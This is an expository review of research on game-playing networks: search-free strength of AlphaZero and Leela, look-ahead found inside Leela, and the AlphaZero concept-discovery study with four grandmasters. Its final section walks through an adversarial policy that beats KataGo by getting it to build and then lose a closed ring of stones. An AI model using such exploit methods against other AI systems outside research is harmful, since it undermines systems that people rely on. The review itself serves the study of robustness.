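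The feature may also be a familiar concept that nobody has recognised yet, as "mine" and "yours" were at first in the Othello network. There is a good case for a new concept only if these explanations fail, and the number of unexplained features is not enough evidence. MAIA-3 learned from human moves, yet Monroe and colleagues could not explain about one in six of the features they sampled. So finding the same proportion in a superhuman engine would not be a sign of superhuman concepts.

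Surprising moves are not necessarily the best place to look for new concepts. In Lin and colleagues' method, up to 30 features are active on every square in each part of each layer, whatever move the network chooses. If some of the features that nobody can describe are new concepts, they are probably active during routine recaptures as well as brilliant sacrifices.

Comparing networks would be more informative than counting features. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for MAIA-3 and for a version of Leela trained on engine games, but looked for features only in MAIA-3. Researchers could apply the method to both and have the same players describe the features without knowing which network each came from. The most promising features would appear in several independently trained engines but not in MAIA-3, consistently change the engine's moves when switched off, and be ones that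 no grandmaster could describe.

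## How much of the play comes from the network without search

If calculation explains the engines' surprising moves, an engine that can't search should play worse and surprise people less. Researchers have tested whether it plays worse by letting networks play alone. A policy network can play the move with the highest prior probability. With a value network, the program rates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the highest-rated position, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

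### Strength without search

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's policy network, without search, in DeepMind's internal tournament of Go programs, which allowed five seconds per move. The network earned an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full engine, a gap so large that the network would almost never win a game between them. But it was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015. The network alone was probably about as strong as a professional player.

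*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 270 million parameters trained to play chess without any search. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each move, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chances.

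In blitz (fast games) on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which the researchers call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached 2,299. The same network received both ratings, so a rating means little unless we know which opponents it was measured against.

The researchers also held a tournament for AlphaZero, Leela and their own networks, and set the rating scale so that the 270-million-parameter network had the same 2,299. Monroe and colleagues later held a similar tournament for Leela's new network design and set the scale the same way.

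| Rating pool | Player | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's Go tournament, 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | not entered | 5,185 |
| Chess tournament, 2024 | AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Chess tournament, 2024 | Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Chess tournament, 2026 | Leela's new design | 2,374 | 2,466 | not entered |

The Go ratings can't be compared with the chess ratings. Ratings from the two chess tournaments are roughly comparable, because two smaller networks that played in both came within 20 points of their earlier ratings.

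Search adds several hundred points in every case where the table allows a comparison, even though the chess engines had only 400 passes of search per move, far fewer than in a serious match. But in the 2024 tournament, Leela's value network alone came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for nearly all of a modest search.

Networks alone also solve many chess puzzles in which a single line wins. Of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, AlphaZero's policy network completely solved 56 per cent, its value network 82 per cent, and AlphaZero with search 96 per cent. Leela's value network also solved 96 per cent. Many of the solutions are sacrifices that look wrong at first, though they aren't novel play.

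None of these measurements is specific to surprising moves. A network could keep most of its strength without search and still fail to play the moves that astonished masters, and AlphaGo's policy network alone would not have played move 37. A direct test would be to give a network the positions in which AlphaZero or AlphaGo Zero surprised experts and record how often, without search, it ranks the engine's move first.

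### What training carries over from search

Calculation may still explain a surprising move that a network plays without searching, because training teaches the network the results of earlier searches, as it did in AlphaGo Zero. The new Leela network learned from games in which an earlier Leela had searched 600 positions before each move. The 270-million-parameter network never searches, but it learned from about 15 billion Stockfish evaluations, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor.

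The network can't have just memorised the answers, because it solved 95 per cent of the puzzles and only 1.3 per cent of their starting positions occurred in its training data. It learned things from Stockfish's searches that apply to new positions, but it didn't learn everything, since Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move was rated 412 points higher in the 2024 tournament.

A network could meet this training target by learning which moves suit which kinds of position, or by learning to calculate a little way ahead between its first layer and its last. We can't tell from its strength alone which it learned.

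### Looking for future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that Leela's policy network calculates future moves internally. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They guessed that if the network calculated a future move, it would store information about that move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

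The researchers needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's winning moves a probability above 10 per cent. From the rest, they kept the puzzles in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

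In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If we count each side's moves separately, the rook move is the third move, and h4 is its landing square. The researchers tested the importance of such squares as follows:

1. They changed the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that Leela gave the winning move a probability below 10 per cent while the smaller network hardly reacted.
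2. They ran Leela's network on the changed position and saved its activations.
3. They ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

If replacing the activations on a square lowers the log odds a lot, the original activations held information that the network needed. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers compared this with the most influential square in each puzzle other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Replacing the activations there lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent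 to 37 per cent.

They also traced how the information travels. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried it from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the strength of that link, a single number, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so this head can't be the only route.

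Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information away from its landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. This is perhaps the study's best evidence of look-ahead, because the piece isn't on that square yet, and what it could do from there should matter only if the network takes the future move into account.

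Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations and the landing square of the first move. The probe was right in 92 per cent of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 per cent when trained on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which Leela was especially likely to look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so in every position. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved, and the effects were generally weaker in the rest. The landing square of the opponent's reply had little influence, which is odd because a player working through a line has to consider the reply. The researchers suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter.

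### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network on positions with longer solutions. Probes predicted the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves better than they did with a random network, although their accuracy fell for later moves and was low for the seventh. The fifth move's landing square usually affected the network's choice, but the size of the effect depended on the pattern of the moves.

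The head in layer 12 responded most strongly to one such pattern, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. Its response seemed not to depend on whether the pattern occurred on moves one to three or two moves later. This head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't. The network therefore seems to reuse the same components at different points in a line, but to have separate components for different kinds of line.

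Jenner and colleagues examined only one line per position, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Replacing the activations on the square where one line's third move lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line. So the network apparently gives some weight to what each first move leads to. Lin and colleagues likewise found that a Leela network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel, through different sets of features.

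Cruz concedes that these results can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A network that had learned a mating pattern with a knight on g6 and a rook on h4 would also need information from both squares. He suggests testing the network on positions unlike any in the training data or under slightly different rules. A network that had memorised patterns should fail these tests more often than one that works out what each piece could do next.

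### Finding a move and rejecting it

Even if a network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In the thousands of puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, Leela's policy network preferred the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose another, usually quieter move in the end. To test whether the network gave up these moves because its look-ahead failed, the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the same puzzles.

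The results were similar to those for puzzles that the network solves. The third move's landing square was again unusually influential. In 62 per cent of the puzzles, the single link in the layer-12 head had a larger effect than all the head's other links combined. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The network had evidently represented the winning line but then chosen a different move. The steering experiment suggested that a learned preference for safety is at least partly responsible for this choice.

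In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move more highly than the position after the move its policy output preferred. The researchers also ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these puzzles, and it gave the winning move 93 per cent of its visits on average. So if such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. They probably never did, and the policy output still favoured the kind of cautious move that works well in ordinary games.

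That caution may improve the network's play overall. Sandmann and colleagues stopped the network after each layer and had the resulting versions play in a tournament, with ratings anchored to a Leela policy network rated 2,292. The network's rating was 1,117 after layer 11, 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 after the last layer. The last layer therefore adds about 600 points, even though it overrules many winning sacrifices. The sharp rise begins at roughly the depth where information about the third move reaches the first move's square. This fits the idea that look-ahead contributes to the network's strength, but earlier layers may also rate lower because they store useful information in a form that the output can't yet use.

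These findings suggest another way a surprising move can arise. The network may find a sacrifice but give it a low prior because its policy favors safer moves. The search outside the network may then select the sacrifice because the value output rates the resulting position highly. So a low prior doesn't show that the network failed to find the move. Move 37 may have a different explanation, because AlphaGo's policy network had learned partly from human games.

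### Whether stronger play means looking further ahead

A network's later layers may do more advanced work without looking further ahead in the game. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied an eight-layer version of MAIA-3. The network takes the player's rating as an input, so a researcher can make it play like a beginner or an expert without changing its weights.

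Litman switched off each of the 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much this changed the network's score for a particular move. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads with larger effects. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2,500, this average moved deeper for every type of move he tested. For moves that attacked the king and queen at once, it moved 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer deeper, and the shift was largest for knight forks.

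The network's growing confidence in good moves does not seem to explain the shift, because quiet moves also shifted deeper. Outright blunders did too, even though the network became less likely to play them as the rating rose.

If the deeper layers were calculating longer lines, the shift should be larger for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one. Litman measured how much larger the shift was for each solution than for the network's best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.15 of a layer for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. The type of move predicted the shift better than the puzzle's difficulty did. The study therefore provides no evidence that a higher rating makes the network look further ahead. The deeper heads may instead be recognising particular kinds of move more precisely. However, MAIA-3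 imitates people, and a network trained on engine games might behave differently.

### Recognising a kind of position and computing a line

A network recognises a kind of position if it chooses a move from features of the current board, without working out what happens next. It computes a line if it works out something about the position after a future move and uses the result to choose. A fork is easy to recognise because both targets are already on the board. A ladder in Go is harder to recognise. One player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it extends diagonally across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the capture works.

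Human beginners learn ladders early because they can follow them one move at a time. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training than other basic ideas. We would expect this if networks learn to recognise patterns more easily than they learn to follow long sequences of moves.

Leela's network seems both to look ahead and to recognise familiar patterns. The effects of blocking a piece's future influence are hard to explain unless the network computes something about later positions. But the layer-12 head responds to a general pattern of capture and follow-up, which looks more like recognising a kind of line. A chess player who sees a familiar combination similarly recognises the idea at once, then checks whether it works in this position.

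If an engine found a surprising move by calculating a line, players could follow that line, and they would need a new concept only if they couldn't see why the final position was good. The engine should also rate the move lower if someone changed a detail that mattered only later in the line, such as whether a defender was on a square where it could stop the checkmate.

If the move came from recognition, no single line of play would explain it, and we would have to find out what the network had recognised. This could be a familiar feature with an unusual weight or a grouping that human players lack. The network should also favour similar moves in positions where the immediate tactics are different. A network trained on search results could still work this way, because it may have kept only what its training examples had in common, even if search justified each one.

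The internal look-ahead found so far extends to about the seventh move, counting both sides, and is weak by then. A network could therefore find a short sacrifice by internal calculation alone, but probably not a move whose benefit appears a hundred moves later. Nobody has run these tests on AlphaGo's networks, which had a different design.

None of these studies traced a famous novel move through a network. Lin and colleagues came closest by tracing the features behind individual candidate moves, but their main example was an easy checkmate in one. Leela's networks are public, so researchers could start by testing them on AlphaZero's published sacrifices. They could check which sacrifices the policy network ranks highest without search, at which layer each one first reaches the top rank, and whether it stays there when they block information about the moves that follow.

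## Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Tracing one sacrifice through a network can show how the network chose that move. To show that the move reflects a concept, researchers would also have to find the same concept in other positions, and if the concept is new, they have no label to search with. Schut and colleagues tried to solve this problem in AlphaZero by looking for directions in its activations that link plans from different games. They discarded directions that seemed useless or familiar, then gave four of the world's best chess players puzzles based on the rest. All four solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

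The team released a preprint in 2023 and published the work in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The two versions agree on most points but differ in a few numbers.

### From two lines of play to a vector

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to find concept vectors without the labelled positions that a probe needs. From a given position, the search selects one line of play and rejects many others that it explored. If there is a reason for that choice, something should distinguish the positions along the selected line from those along a rejected one.

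For each starting position, the researchers therefore looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

- z⁺ₜ is the list of a layer's activations after t moves of the line AlphaZero chose.
- z⁻ₜ is the same list for a line it rejected.
- v · z is the weighted sum v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …, which measures how strongly the supposed concept is present.

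Minimising the sum of the absolute weights pushes most of them to zero, so v depends on only a few activations. Schut and colleagues want this because they define a concept as containing nothing irrelevant. As printed, the inequalities also allow an all-zero v, so a solver needs some minimum gap between the two sides.

Suppose a layer has three activations and the required gap is 2. After one move, the activations are (3, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 1) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1). Subtracting the rejected line from the chosen one gives (2, 0, −1) and (2, −1, 0). The sparsest vector that gives a gap of 2 both times is (1, 0, 0), so the "concept" is whatever the first activation responds to.

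The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

In a real layer, a vector that satisfies the inequalities is too easy to find. Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, while a line ten moves long gives only ten inequalities. The researchers added more by comparing the chosen line with lines that branched off from it later, but even 50 inequalities are few for 16,384 adjustable weights. Some vector will satisfy them for almost any two lines, including lines that AlphaZero chose between for no general reason. Evidence of a concept therefore has to come from what the vector does in other positions, not from the fact that it exists.

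To test this, the researchers searched for prototypes, other positions in which the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected line at every step. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", though they warn that any such label oversimplifies. Chess players already talk about switching play from one wing to the other, so anything new in AlphaZero's concept probably concerns when to switch.

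### Where AlphaZero's games differ from human games

The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, because they expected these to be more complex. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other. They then searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions' policy networks preferred different moves.

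To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran two sets of positions through AlphaZero's network, 17,184 from its own games and as many from grandmasters' games. They then calculated the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation were always twice another, for example, the two would add only one to the rank.

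| | AlphaZero's games | Human games | Maximum possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 728 | 730 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 8,269 | 7,857 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 88 | 86 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,771 | 6,544 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and they searched layers 19 and 23 because the gap was largest there. They argue that a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games doesn't explain the gap, because those games have a slightly lower rank than human games at the input.

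That reply is weaker than it looks, because the rank of the input depends mostly on which pieces appear on which squares, and little on which of those placements occur together. Suppose some human games have a white bishop on g5 and others have a black pawn on h6, but none has both. AlphaZero's games include some with only the bishop, some with only the pawn, and some with both. For these two features alone, the input has a rank of 2 in each set. But if the network has a third activation that responds only when the bishop and the pawn are both there, its activations have a rank of 2 for the human games and 3 for AlphaZero's. The extra direction represents a combination that a beginner could describe. Some or all of the 412 extra directions could be like this.

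### Teaching a weaker network first

Most of the vectors were likely to be useless, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that helped to teach another network. For each vector, they went through these steps:

1. They collected prototypes and divided them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the student, they chose the latest version of AlphaZero from its own training that agreed with the finished network about the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
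3. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on the training set.
4. They counted how often the two networks preferred the same move on the test set.

In the third step, the student's error on each position was the sum, over all the legal moves a, of

T(a) · log(T(a) / S(a)),

where T(a) is the probability that the finished network gives the move and S(a) is the student's. The sum is zero when the two networks agree completely.

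This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. Schut and colleagues report the figure in the sentence about choosing the student, so it isn't clear how many vectors were removed because the student learned nothing and how many because there was no suitable student.

In the published examples, the student had completed 16,000 training steps. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had done after more ordinary self-play. This extra self-play lasted between 10,000 and 100,000 epochs according to the preprint, and between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations according to the *PNAS* version. The student can't have memorised the answers, because the test positions were new to it.

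A network improves by copying a stronger one on almost any positions, so the researchers also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This student improved much less. But the student trained on prototypes did better on random positions as well as on prototypes of its concept. The prototypes were evidently good teaching material for chess in general, so only part of the gain can have come from the particular concept.

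The student was also a weak player, taken from the stage of training at which Kramnik thought the network had only a crude idea of material. A lesson that improves such a network could teach something masters have known for a century. The filter shows that a vector picks out positions with something learnable in common, but not that the concept is new to people. The researchers used a separate filter for that.

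### What the novelty score compares

For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues again compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. They took the main directions in which a layer's activations vary across each set of games, and asked how closely they could rebuild a concept vector from each set of directions. The score is

‖v − v_H‖ − ‖v − v_A‖.

Here v_H is the closest approximation to v that can be built from k directions found in human games, v_A is the equivalent for AlphaZero's games, and the double bars denote the length of the remainder. Suppose a layer has two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the main direction in human games is the first activation and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is the second, the remainders have lengths 0.8 and 0.6, and the novelty score is 0.2. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1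 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter, so about 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both.

Both sets of activations in this comparison come from AlphaZero's network, one for positions that grandmasters reached and the other for positions that AlphaZero reached. The score therefore measures which set of games a vector fits better, not anything in a human mind.

Grandmasters have many concepts that hardly affect the positions in their games. If they all know a queen sacrifice but believe it fails, they will often consider it but almost never play it. Positions that follow the sacrifice will be rare in human games and perhaps common in AlphaZero's, so a vector for it could score as novel even though every grandmaster has the concept. Conversely, grandmasters may often reach positions in which a plan nobody has thought of would win. Because those positions occur in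 human games, a vector for the plan could score as familiar.

The score may also be biased in the vectors' favour, because they came from AlphaZero's games. It would help to know how a vector for an ordinary concept, such as a fork, scores when extracted from the same games. The filter did reject more than a quarter of the vectors, so passing it isn't automatic.

Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because they distrust verbal ones. They argue that any description of a concept uses existing words and so makes the concept sound familiar. They add that a complex new idea will be related to general ones, such as sacrifice or long-term weakness, but may still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. This is a fair objection to dismissing a concept because its summary sounds familiar. But their test compares two sets of games rather than two sets of concepts, so most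 of the evidence that people lacked these concepts has to come from the grandmasters.

### Whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's moves

As with a direction that a probe finds, AlphaZero might make no use of a vector that passes both filters.

The preprint includes an amplification test of whether a concept vector stands for a concept that AlphaZero uses. The researchers strengthened the vector within the network's activations and checked the effect on the network's choice of move. If AlphaZero uses the concept, strengthening the vector should favour moves that suit the concept. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, mentions related experiments on language models, where researchers controlled a model's output by adding or subtracting vectors they had found by contrasting pairs of examples.

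Schut and colleagues ran the amplification test on themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess positions that people had already sorted by strategic idea, but not on the new concepts. So the test gives only indirect support to the claim that AlphaZero uses the new vectors when it plays. The test does not appear in the main text of the *PNAS* version.

### The study of four grandmasters

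*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world championship title of some kind. The *PNAS* version does not name them, and nobody has published which player got which scores. Kramnik was an unusual choice for a study of what was new to human players, because he had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero's chess for several years.

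The study had three phases. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The player then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, including the main continuations from its search. Finally, the player tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers never said which concept a puzzle illustrated or explained the concepts in words, because they reasoned that chess players are used to learning themes from sets of puzzles.

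| Grandmaster | Before | After | In the preprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The counts come from the *PNAS* version and match the preprint's percentages except in the last row, where 7 of 15 would be 47 per cent. The 15 is probably a misprint for 16, because the *PNAS* table gives this player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. Otherwise, one puzzle may have been dropped without the percentage being updated. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 or 52 (47 or 46 per cent) after it. Nearly half of the 11 extra solutions came from the player who had solved none before the lesson.

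Each player had a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is correct, since the total gain was 11 puzzles across 13 concepts. But the standard error is too small if it was calculated in the usual way from the spread between concepts. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11, it must be at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures. The gain may still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin, and this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent although they come from only four people.

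### Bishop to g5

Schut and colleagues describe one concept most fully. A grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on it before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the earlier puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3.

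This costs White no time, because Black has spent a move on the pawn. The main line in AlphaZero's search then continues:

- On move 11 White captures a knight on d4, and Black recaptures with a pawn.
- On move 12 White's queen takes that pawn. Black moves a knight to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen by a bishop.
- On move 13 White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn.
- Black's bishop takes the queen, and on move 14 White's bishop takes that bishop.

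White comes out two points behind but with the better position, because Black's pawn is on h6 and not h7.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea. They think the new part is using it to prepare a queen sacrifice that brings no immediate return. But the Lichess commentary gives a simpler reason for the bishop move. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and push a pawn to f5, with a good position. The pawn on h6 makes that push less effective. A grandmaster could therefore solve the puzzle by choosing the move for this reason, without seeing the sacrifice.

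Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White moves the queen to d2 on move 21 and prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, beside its own king. In AlphaZero's main line, the pawn advances on move 26, Black's queen takes it with check, and White's king moves into the corner. White gives up another pawn two moves later, then a knight, and comes out with the better position. The grandmaster did not find the queen move, but after seeing the solution explained that it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for the later advance.

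In both puzzles, White makes a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice, but it is hard to say what concept they share. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive aims. That description fits much good chess and would not help a player recognise another example of it. They admit that it may not be clear what makes these applications of known principles a distinct concept.

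To learn more about the new concept, the researchers drew a graph connecting its vector to vectors for familiar concepts. The connections depend on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The graph links the new concept to the amount of space White controls. White tends to have little space before the concept occurs and a lot afterward, which fits a plan for gaining space. The concept is also linked in both directions with recapturing, perhaps because AlphaZero gives up material and later wins some of it back. These links relate the concept to familiar ideas, but they don't distinguish it from thousands of ordinary plans that also gain space and involve recaptures.

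The preprint also includes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. This failure is as hard to interpret as a success. The concept may have been too difficult to learn from four examples, or the vector may have grouped positions that share nothing a person could use. With only four puzzles before and four after, a single oversight can also erase a small gain.

### What else could have raised the scores

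Schut and colleagues accept that a sample of four players can only provide a proof of concept. They say they needed players of this strength because weaker players might have lacked ideas that other people already had. A larger sample would show whether the improvement was real, but not what caused it.

The researchers say they assigned puzzles at random to the phases before and after the lesson, so easier puzzles in the second phase could explain part of the rise in puzzles solved but probably not all of it. If the lesson had made no difference and the players were always going to solve the same 37 puzzles, a random division would put 13 or fewer of them in the first phase only about 2 or 3 times in 100.

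Random assignment doesn't control for anything that changes between the phases. After seeing a dozen solutions, a grandmaster knows that the natural move is often wrong in this study and that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves and strange sacrifices. The player may then search longer for such moves, and so do better without having learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that elite players already look for hidden ideas routinely, so such a hint should help them less than it would help weaker players. That may be true, but the same players found only a quarter of the solutions in the first phase, so they had plenty of room to improve with a hint.

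A comparison group that wasn't taught the concepts would have distinguished between these explanations. Some players could have solved both sets of puzzles without seeing any solutions, and others could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions unrelated to the concepts. The researchers made the second kind of comparison for the student network, which also learned something from random positions, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters. The four players each had little time, so adding one would have meant testing fewer concepts, and the researchers preferred to test more. They published all the puzzles, so anyone with access to strong players could run the missing comparison.

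The scoring also leaves some doubt about what the players learned, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Players who improved may have found better moves or become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. Matching AlphaZero usually means finding a better move, since it is much stronger than the players, but in some positions another move may be just as good. Checking each answer with a second engine would show how often equally good moves were marked wrong.

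The improvement is weak evidence against the Lichess commentary's suggestion that weaker calculation was the problem, because nobody becomes much better at calculation by looking through a dozen puzzles. But the solutions may have shown the players which lines were worth calculating. If White's queen is under attack, most players stop calculating and look for a way to save it. Someone who has just seen AlphaZero leave its queen to be captured may look two moves further. This would be a real improvement, and the player could describe it in ordinary chess terms.

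### New to the players or beyond them

If a better study confirmed that grandmasters learn these concepts from examples, the concepts would have been new to those players, or at least new in the form AlphaZero uses, but not beyond human understanding. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes them in its abstract as "at the frontier of human understanding". Its method could hardly have found a concept far beyond that frontier and shown that it was there, because the first filter kept only concepts that a weak network could learn from a small set of examples, and the study counted a concept as a success only if people could learn it too.

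Fast learning also makes it harder to argue that the concepts had novel content. If four examples are enough, the player probably already understood most of what the concept involves. A grandmaster who learns to provoke a pawn advance before sacrificing a queen needs the ideas of a weakness, an exposed king and compensation, and has had them all since childhood. The new part may be the connection between them. But four solved puzzles can give an expert a lot of information, since each comes with long lines of best play, and children learn new words from fewer examples. So quick learning doesn't rule out a new concept, but it is what we would expect if the players were combining old ones.

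Schut and colleagues don't try to separate these possibilities, and their term "superhuman knowledge" covers both. For example, they see AlphaZero switching between the two sides of the board more readily than humans do, which an engine could do by giving familiar concepts different weights.

A sorting test would come closer to showing that players had acquired a new grouping. Every puzzle in the final phase belonged to a concept the player had studied, so players never had to recognise that a concept did not apply. A sorting test would mix these puzzles with similar-looking positions in which the natural move is correct. Players who had learned only to distrust natural moves would fail on the added positions, so success on both kinds would suggest that players had learned the concept. If they could reliably tell the two kinds apart but still couldn't explain the difference in existing terms,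 even with unlimited time to analyse, there would be good reason to say that AlphaZero had taught them something they could not have assembled for themselves.

The five concepts on which scores didn't rise are more likely than the others to include one beyond human players. All 13 concepts had passed a filter that required a student network to learn them, so a weak network improved on these five where a grandmaster did not. But the network made 50 passes through its examples, while the grandmaster studied four puzzles in a limited time, and only one person attempted each concept. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them play moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. If several grandmasters still could not learn one of these concepts after months of such practice, it would be the first serious candidate for a concept beyond human players.

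## Positions in which superhuman engines fail

Superhuman engines misjudge some positions that a beginner would judge correctly. These failures help show what a network represents, because two interpretations of an activation that both fit ordinary positions can differ in unusual ones. Suppose an activation in a Go network is high for every safe group of stones in a thousand ordinary games. It might represent that the group is safe, or only that it has plenty of empty points next to it. To tell which, researchers need to test the network on a group that has plenty of adjacent empty points but is still doomed. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, so researchers may have to construct them.

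### Rings of stones in Go

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of a Go board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A player may not fill the last liberty of their own stones unless the move captures something. So if a group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, the opponent can never capture it, because they would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive. A group without two eyes may survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. If it can do neither, it is dead, even while it is still on the board.

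Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too early by passing. They blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It wins like this:

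1. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

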